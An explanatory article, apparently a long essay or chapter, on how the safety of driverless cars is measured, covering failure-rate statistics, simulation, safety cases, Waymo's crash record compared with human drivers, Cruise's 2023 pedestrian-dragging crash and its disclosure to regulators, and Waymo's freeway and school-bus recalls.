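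Restarting the count with every version is too strict, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged, but ignoring updates is too lenient because a bad fix can make a system much worse, as Littlewood and Strigini warned. Only long use without failures gives real assurance that a fix hasn't done so. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would weaken the statistics. The pooled miles are a reasonable measure of how its service has performed so far, but they are weaker evidence about the latest release.

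Moving cars to new places causes a similar difficulty. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a 2016 mailing-list thread on the RAND report, Thomas added that the test miles must come "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human miles they are compared with. Waymo says that the cities in its safety data get no appreciable snow, so those data can't show how its cars would do in a Minneapolis winter.

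*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much old miles should count after such a move. In its example, a car has driven through autumn and winter without a failure and is about to drive in the same city in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so an assessor is 90% confident that summer will be no worse. On the most pessimistic reading of the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 winter situations count as only about 120 summer ones. The benefit of more winter driving also levels off, so even a huge winter record can't fully replace summer driving.

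That example moves from harder conditions to easier ones. A company taking its cars from Phoenix to somewhere snowy can't claim that the new conditions are probably no worse, so the method helps it much less. The paper also assumes the software stays the same and leaves updates to future work.

Failures that cluster violate the assumption of independence. If deaths came in groups of ten with a shared cause, 96 deaths would be only about ten separate events, and the margin of error would be about 60% instead of 20%. For a common-cause failure, miles may be the wrong thing to count. The GPS receiver on the *Marco Polo* worked until the night its date jumped back to 2004, and no amount of sailing before then would have exposed the fault. For city-wide events, the relevant count is the number of such events a fleet has been through. Three years without a fleet-wide failure rule out only a rate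 above about one a year, whether the fleet has ten cars or 10,000.

### Counting smaller crashes

Because deaths are rare, the simplest solution is to count something more common. In the same thread, Bishop proposed counting crashes. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet would then need only 1.6 million crash-free miles.

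Estimating deaths from crashes works if the ratio between them stays the same. US drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A driverless car may have a different ratio because it makes different mistakes. It might rarely have minor crashes but fail to slow for a stationary vehicle at 70 mph, as the hands-free Fords did. Its low crash count would then understate the risk of death. Bishop's point about seat belts also applies only to people inside vehicles, not to pedestrians such as Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed.

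Data on human drivers are also less reliable for minor crashes, because police learn of nearly every death but not every minor crash. Correcting for unreported crashes roughly doubles Kalra and Paddock's human crash rate, from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles, so a company could look twice as good or as bad depending on which figure it used. Serious injuries seem the best compromise because they are more common than deaths and more likely than minor crashes to have the same causes as deaths.

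### Simulated miles and replayed crashes

A simulator can produce rare hazards on demand. Imagine that a child runs out from behind a bus once in a million miles. A car would have to drive 10 billion miles to meet 10,000 such children, but a simulator can stage 10,000 variations without endangering anyone. If the simulated car hits the child in 20 of them, the estimated rate is

(1 / 1,000,000) × (20 / 10,000) = 2 per billion miles

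In *importance sampling*, engineers test dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then scale the result back down. The estimated failure rate depends on how often each situation really occurs and on how closely the simulated pedestrians, streets and sensors resemble real ones. It leaves out any hazard that nobody thought to simulate, even a common one.

Cheap computing has not solved the problem. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini observed that testers could run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but that their confidence would then depend on whether the test equipment was trustworthy and judged the results correctly.

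Engineers can also replay real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat the mistakes that kill people now. But crashes between human drivers don't include mistakes that only a machine would make, such as discarding a pedestrian's past movement every time it reclassifies her. The rule of three also applies to replays, so a perfect score on 50 of them would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

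Test drives with a safety driver need simulation too. When the driver or a monitoring program brakes in time, nobody sees what would otherwise have happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Someone has to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the model may be wrong.

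### Starting from what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that testers know nothing about a car except its mileage, but the car's engineers know more. With *Bayesian* methods, they can start with a belief about the failure rate, based on the design and earlier tests, and revise it as the miles accumulate.

The obvious danger is that an optimistic starting belief will do most of the work. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a cautious version called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. In a simple case, an assessor has a confidence of θ that the death rate is no higher than some low value s. The least favourable possibility is that the car is either exactly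 that good or just worse than the human rate h. After n miles without a death,

confidence that the car beats people = θ·exp(−sn) / (θ·exp(−sn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−hn))

Suppose s is a tenth of the human rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car's failure rate is at most s needs about 76 million failure-free miles to become 95% confident that it is no higher than the human rate. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 300 million, slightly more than the 275 million needed when the car is treated as a sealed box.

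A good deal therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. One source for it is the developer's history. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. But the earlier projects must resemble the new one, and somebody must have established that they succeeded, which is the original problem again when failures are very rare.

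A log may show that a car's safety monitor failed four times without showing whether the monitor braked for nothing or missed a real hazard each time. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who use such coarse data can reach "dangerously optimistic conclusions" even when they try to be cautious. An operator that wants its fleet's miles to count as evidence of safety should record the type of each failure and which software was running.

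Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal to release cars in stages, with each safe stage supporting a slightly larger one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 50 million miles without a death give a 91% chance that the next 5 million will pass without one, even with no other evidence. That may be enough to justify the next small step, as long as conditions stay the same, but it is too weak to prove a car safe indefinitely.

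### Safety cases

A *safety case* combines these kinds of evidence in a structured argument. It starts with a claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk in a given city, and breaks it into smaller claims about particular hazards, each with its own evidence. The evidence might be track tests for braking and simulation for children behind buses. Waymo says it sets acceptance criteria and checks every candidate software release against them, so it can make the argument without first driving hundreds of millions of new miles. Waymo's analyses cover the car's architecture, driving behaviour and operations, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025).

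A safety case requires people to write down their assumptions. If Uber had been required to argue in writing that its car could handle pedestrians outside a crosswalk, someone would probably have noticed that the designers hadn't allowed for them. In newer approaches, reviewers also look for *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

A long, careful safety case can still omit a hazard. The company usually writes it and chooses the acceptance criteria, so outside review is important. As Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993, people also tend to combine test results, good engineering practice and past success informally. Combining them rigorously gives stronger evidence than any one of them alone, but still falls well short of showing that the chance of failure is as low as one in a billion.

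Experience on the road can test the argument afterwards. Waymo uses its crash record to check the process that approved its cars, and reasons that good results in existing cities make the process more credible in the next one. The formula for repeated success gives a process that has worked in five cities a six-in-seven chance of working in a sixth, if the sixth resembles the others.

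## Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

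| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (55 fewer crashes) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (841 fewer) |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (357 fewer) |

Compared with human drivers, Waymo shows a larger drop in serious crashes than in injury crashes overall. A system that avoided small mistakes but occasionally made a terrible one would show the opposite pattern. No other driverless system has evidence this good that it does better than people at avoiding both severe harm and ordinary errors.

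### Three serious crashes instead of 58

A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 crashes implies that people would have had about 58 serious crashes and Waymo had 3. Three is a small number, and with a little more or less luck it could have been one or seven. Let m be the number of serious crashes that Waymo's true rate would produce, on average, over this distance. If crashes come independently at a constant rate, then

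chance of 3 or fewer = exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)

The chance of 3 or fewer crashes falls to 2.5% when m rises to 8.8, and the chance of 3 or more falls to 2.5% when m drops to about 0.6. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or from 1% to 15% of the human figure.

The range is wide, but all of it is far below the human rate. The top of the interval would reach the human rate only if Waymo had overestimated the human figure, or exaggerated its own mileage, by a factor of more than six.

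The count could be slightly too low. Waymo calls a crash serious only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. But even if five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the top of the interval would rise only to 27% of the human rate.

Small changes in the headline percentage mean very little. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction over 170 million miles. The figure rose to 94% at 220 million miles and is now 95%. The last increase doesn't show that the software improved, because it came from about three more months in which the expected total rose from 50 to 58 and Waymo's own count stayed at three.

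### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's own researchers developed the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark.

The comparison takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires from every company operating automated vehicles. The human crash rate comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Some parts of a county are more dangerous than others, so the researchers weight the human rate toward the areas where Waymo drives most.

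The crash rates count vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but comparing it with the figure of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

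NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers divide the police-reported figure by 0.68. This correction helps Waymo only a little. Without it, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The researchers don't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any unreported human crashes of those kinds make Waymo look worse than it should.

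The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, for both Waymo and human drivers. If another car hits a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo, just as a crash involving a blameless human driver counts in the benchmark.

The researchers could not adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than most people do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

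### What happened in the serious crashes

Waymo's figures for each city imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area. Public reports suggest which crashes these were.

On November 3, 2023, a car fleeing the highway patrol ran a red light in San Francisco, hit a Waymo and another car, and then struck two pedestrians on the sidewalk, one of whom suffered major injuries. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* draws on local news and Waymo's report to the regulator.

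In January 2025, also in San Francisco, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car died, according to Highways News' *San Francisco*. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

On September 14, 2025, in Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right. A second vehicle then ran over the rider and drove off. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian (Boing Boing, 2025).

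According to these accounts, a human driver or rider started all three crashes, although the Tempe account comes mainly from Waymo. Anyone who reduces Waymo's total to zero for this reason would also have to remove blameless drivers, such as those who were sitting at red lights, from the human benchmark.

Another death occurred after the period covered by the data and outside the five areas. On August 7, 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, FOX 4 reported in *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo was empty and had slowed down beforehand.

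On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old who was crossing in the middle of a block in a Santa Monica school zone. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation, which it describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

A few more cases could noticeably change the serious-crash figure. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver was seriously hurt (The Machine Record reproduces the report). Waymo's total for the Phoenix area can include at most one serious crash, so it probably doesn't include this one yet. Waymo reported two more crashes with serious injuries after June, in Los Angeles and Atlanta. In both, a human driver had already hit someone else before reaching the Waymo.

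Adding those three would double the count to six, but Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the total distance has grown too. Human drivers would have had about 73 serious crashes over the distance Waymo had covered by the end of October. If Waymo had no others, the reduction would still be about 92%.

### Checks from outside the company

Critics have asked for more independent studies because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Quartz reported this complaint and two others, that the data include few severe crashes and that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

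Waymo's main answer is to publish its data. Anyone can download the mileage, the benchmark and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers, and redo the calculation. Outsiders can therefore catch arithmetic mistakes, but they still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage.

The IIHS, the insurers' institute that has studied supervised cars, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded many as duplicates, and others because the car was under manual control or had merely scraped a parking gate, which left 736 crashes. They read the description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company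 branding. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

Driverless Waymos had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly matching Waymo's own result.

The institute's results varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the institute's figure also includes crashes without injuries. The institute also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including suburbs, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets its cars use most. This weighting seems right in principle, but Waymo's overall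 result for serious crashes depends heavily on it, because San Francisco accounts for about 33 of the 58 serious crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers.

One way to test this is to exclude San Francisco. The result still holds, but with more uncertainty. Waymo then has one serious crash where human drivers would have had about 25, and the top of the 95% interval is 22% of the human rate.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. If Waymo's cars are especially good at avoiding one type, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes, however many miles they drove. The mix is consistent with Waymo's findings about intersections and single-vehicle crashes, but it can't show whether the total number of crashes is high or low.

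Insurance claims give another view. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted liability claims, which people bring when they hold the other side responsible, so this measure comes closer to fault than a crash count does. A first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injuries. A second covered 25 million miles:

| Compared with | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
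|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The second row addresses the suspicion that Waymo does well mainly because its cars are new. Newer cars had fewer claims, but they closed very little of the gap with Waymo. Swiss Re has expertise in claims, but it partnered with Waymo, so the IIHS study is better evidence for critics who want an independent source.

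Waymo's good record also does not extend to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers, who are a better comparison for a taxi service than the average motorist. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, while its competitor Cruise had many more.

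### Where the improvement is smallest

Waymo also breaks its injury crashes down by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
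| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided. Waymo's *New Study* attributes this largely to its cars' ability to detect and respond to vehicles running red lights.

Waymo's improvement over human drivers is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes but about 17% of those expected of human drivers. This is partly because a car has much less control over the driver behind it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

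A car that brakes for no visible reason risks being hit from behind. If Waymo's cars did this often, we would expect other drivers to hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars, but they hit them less often. Some of the 88 cases may still have involved needless braking, but the lower rate suggests that it isn't common enough to cancel the benefits of driving smoothly the rest of the time.

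### What the comparison leaves out

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive people can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If their rate of serious crashes were a third of the average, they would have had about 19 over the distance Waymo drove, compared with Waymo's 3. Even the top of the interval for Waymo's rate would be less than half of theirs.

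Deaths are another matter. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and a rough calculation bears this out. At the 2022 national rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, people would have had three or four deaths over Waymo's distance. Its cars were in at least two fatal crashes in the five areas during that time. A fleet no better than the national average would have two or fewer about 30% of the time. (The national rate includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed, not vehicles in fatal crashes, so this is only a guide.)

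The drop in serious crashes makes a drop in deaths likely, since the two mostly have the same causes. The size of the drop in deaths is hard to estimate. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes killed someone, if public reports identify those crashes correctly, so deaths may fall by less than 95%.

All of these results are for surface streets. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and recurring failures on freeways later led California to bar its fleet from them. The city record can't be used to judge Waymo's safety on freeways, because a stationary car is usually a nuisance at a city junction but can kill people in 65 mph traffic.

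A Waymo also carries fewer people who could get hurt, because it has no driver and, between trips, no passengers. This must account for some of the reduction in injuries. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82%. This is a good reply, and the results for pedestrians and cyclists support it, since they are outside the car whether it is empty or full.

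Finally, a crash rate doesn't capture dangerous driving that hasn't hurt anyone yet. For example, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymos in Austin illegally passed stopped school buses.

### The people who are still involved

Nobody in a Waymo has to watch the road, so Waymo's crash rate, unlike a supervised car's, doesn't depend on a driver who may grow complacent and stop paying attention.

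When a Waymo car meets an uncommon situation it can't interpret, it can contact a *remote assistant*, an employee or contractor who gives it more information about its surroundings while the software continues to drive. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier paper by Kusano and colleagues, describes a service with no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows the industry's best practices.

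A remote assistant responds when a car requests help and, unlike Bainbridge's operators, doesn't have to watch for rare failures. But a car requests help only when its software detects a problem. If the software misinterprets the road without detecting the error, the car will carry on, as the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot did when it had the wrong position. Remote assistance therefore does little to prevent the failures that a supervising driver is supposed to catch, and an assistant can also give a wrong answer.

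Waymo's published crash rate includes the effect of its remote assistants, good or bad. Outsiders can't easily isolate that effect, partly because the federal crash form uses one category for people who control a vehicle remotely and people who only advise it. To judge how much the record depends on assistants, researchers would need to know how often the cars request help, how often the advice is wrong and what the cars do when no one answers.

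Riders have the smallest role. Waymo requires them to wear seat belts, which protect them in a crash but don't prevent one, and a rider who sees a hazard cannot brake.

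## Rare failures that stopped driverless fleets

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, has twice restricted a company's driverless fleet over failures that barely affect crash rates. In October 2023, it suspended the permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from freeways over a series of incidents that, by Waymo's account, included no collisions.

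### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in downtown San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and drove away. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find out why the car had moved. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had struck her, and got the car's own position wrong. Fortune (2024) reports that the software classified the impact as a side collision and began to pull over without detecting that someone was under the wheels. If it had classified the crash correctly, it would have made an emergency stop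 and stayed there.

Pulling over after a minor side collision is a sensible rule, because most crashes on city streets are slight and a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a second one. The rule probably reduces harm in nearly every crash it applies to, but here it caused terrible harm. A human driver who had just seen a person fall in front of the car would almost certainly have looked before driving on. Cruise had staff who could communicate with the car remotely, but the investigation could not establish what they saw that evening.

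Only one car failed, but every Cruise car had the same rule, so in November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 to change it. Cruise estimated that without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have a serious crash about once every 5 million miles. If Cruise's estimate was right, this failure alone would have caused 5% to 50% as many serious crashes per mile as those drivers have.

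That estimate is hard to check. Cruise had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver by then, and one event in 5 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from once in 200 million miles to once in 900,000. At the highest rate, this fault alone would be several times as dangerous as an ordinary driver. Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's cars also had more crashes per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, so the company couldn't point to a good general record while it fixed the fault.

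### What Cruise told the regulators

The DMV did not suspend Cruise until October 24. According to Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that its car had moved forward again and dragged the pedestrian.

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. The review found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings that morning. Cruise's representatives had planned to play a video of the whole crash and let officials see for themselves, but connection problems apparently spoiled the playback, and nobody in the meetings mentioned the dragging. Welch (2024) reports in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that the review described Cruise's approach to regulators as adversarial and that General Motors, which owned most of Cruise,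 blamed poor leadership.

The review did not conclude that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone. It was detailed but not independent. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors'. In November 2024, in a case brought by federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had given the government a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

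Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide within days of the suspension. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and in December the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Some cars returned to the road with people at the wheel, but the driverless taxis never came back. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

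The software failure and the company's silence about it are hard to separate, though the silence may have done the company more damage. A regulator can't drive a fleet for hundreds of millions of miles to find its rarest failures, so it depends on the operator to describe them when they happen. Once an operator has left out the worst part of its worst crash, its other reports are also less reliable evidence. The suspension was therefore defensible even if the dragging was a once-in-50-million-mile event.

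### Waymo in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's crash figures are good, but they cover surface streets, not freeways. By November 2026, Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
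|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better warning of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Paused freeway driving, then recalled 3,871 cars in June |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on November 6 |
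| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Paused freeway driving nationally after California's order, then recalled 4,488 cars |

Waymo's account of the spring incidents, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes those in May to software that sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

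The second cause is an error in how the software weighs possible paths. Driving software generally gives each path a penalty and chooses the one with the lowest. A path close to a merging lorry gets a high penalty, and so should a path through a line of cones. If the penalty for the lorry is too large or the penalty for the cones too small, the path with the lowest penalty leads between the cones, even when the software has detected them. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble began as the lanes were merging, which fits this explanation.

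Slade also wrote that the car went through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police, and that he "felt utterly helpless" (post in Barmann (2026), *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). This is one frightened passenger's account, but the June software also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, so Waymo evidently found something to correct there.

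The June update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by June 29. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, but at the end of July Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported that the return was still gradual.

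The next recall filing describes the autumn incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight by November 6 and three more on November 9. The November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). More cars drove past the cones three days later.

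These counts don't show whether the June repair helped. Waymo listed 13 incursions over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn, but the fleet had grown, and nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars handled correctly in either period. The spring filing also refers to "other events" that it doesn't describe. The repair may have halved the error rate while the fleet encountered twice as many closures, but it clearly did not make the problem rare enough.

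### Why the same error appears in many cars

Two cars with the same software and map that approach the same cones from the same lane will usually calculate nearly the same path. Small differences in traffic or light may change the path, but the cars don't differ in temperament or experience as human drivers do. If one car goes wrong at a badly marked closure, the next one probably will too.

Suppose that 100 cars pass each of 1,000 road closures. If human drivers each have a 0.1% chance of misreading any closure, they will make about 100 errors, scattered over almost as many sites. If the cars instead share software that reads 999 of the closures correctly and misreads one every time, they will also make 100 errors, all at one site. The error rate is 0.1% in both cases, but with the shared software, one crew has to deal with 100 cars that misread the closure rather than one.

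Of the 13 incursions that Waymo listed in spring, 12 fell on two days. If the incursions had been independent, the chance of any day having five or more would have been about 0.1%. This is good evidence of a shared cause, though the software may not be the only cause. Road crews close more lanes on some nights than on others, and a confusing row of cones will mislead groups of human drivers too. The filing doesn't show whether the seven Bay Area cars entered one closure or several.

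New hardware offers limited protection against these failures. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, but the November recall also included the sixth, which has different sensors. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two generations of one company's system, trained and tested by the same teams, are much less independent than such programs.

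Unlike unconnected drivers, a fleet can limit such errors by sharing warnings. As soon as one car enters a closed lane, the operator can tell every other car to avoid that stretch of road. If each group of spring incursions took place at a single site, immediate warnings might have reduced the total from 13 to three. But the operator would first have to detect the mistake, which is difficult when the software misreads the road without any sign of trouble.

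### One repair for every car

Shared software also makes repairs quick. An ordinary recall depends on owners taking their cars to a garage, and many never do. Waymo owns its cars and sends them new software wirelessly. In the best-documented example, one update introduced a fault across the fleet and another removed it.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. This did no harm until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a Waymo waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove past it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this explanation and reports 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14 and no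 collisions.

Waymo had installed the software release on most of its cars by mid-September. Its engineers detected the first known failure through monitoring on September 22 and found the cause in October. All 3,067 affected cars had the correction by November 17, eight weeks after the first known failure, which would be unusually fast for any other kind of car.

A slower rollout might have missed the fault too. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had tried the release on 5% of its cars for four weeks, those cars would have driven about 400,000 miles, with a 72% chance of no citation. Close monitoring would have done better, because citations miss many violations. But a fault that appears once in a million miles will often go undetected in a trial of ordinary size.

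The repair also fixed less than it seemed to. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified took place after the repair was finished (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The total number of incidents is confidential. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six more, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*).

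A later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo in Austin on January 12, 2026. When a school bus stopped to pick up children, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

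Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The robotaxi behaved better than the drivers around it that morning until a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The November repair could not have prevented this, because it corrected a mistake in how the software reasoned about priority vehicles and changed nothing about the remote assistants. An update reaches every car, but it fixes only the cause that engineers have found, and several causes can produce the same dangerous behaviour.

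Waymo has sometimes dealt with rare failures by restricting its cars until engineers understand the fault. In May 2026 it recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that every affected car had already received an interim remedy.

### When the lights went out

Many cars in a fleet can also fail at once when conditions in the city change. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights over a large area. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, some for long periods, and the company suspended its service.

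Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. These requests are normally few and scattered, but during the power cut they came all at once, so a queue built up and cars waited in the road for an answer.

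Asking for help at a dead traffic light is cautious behaviour, and it causes a blockage only when hundreds of cars do it within the same few hours. Testing one car at one dark junction would therefore not have exposed the problem. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and make fewer requests.

### California's order

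On November 9, 2026, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. (The DMV's account doesn't give the date, but the recall filing describes three cars entering a coned-off lane that day.) At about the same time, another Waymo came upon a *traffic break* on Interstate 280, where police cars slow or block all lanes to hold back traffic. The Waymo tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder, until police blocked the shoulder too.

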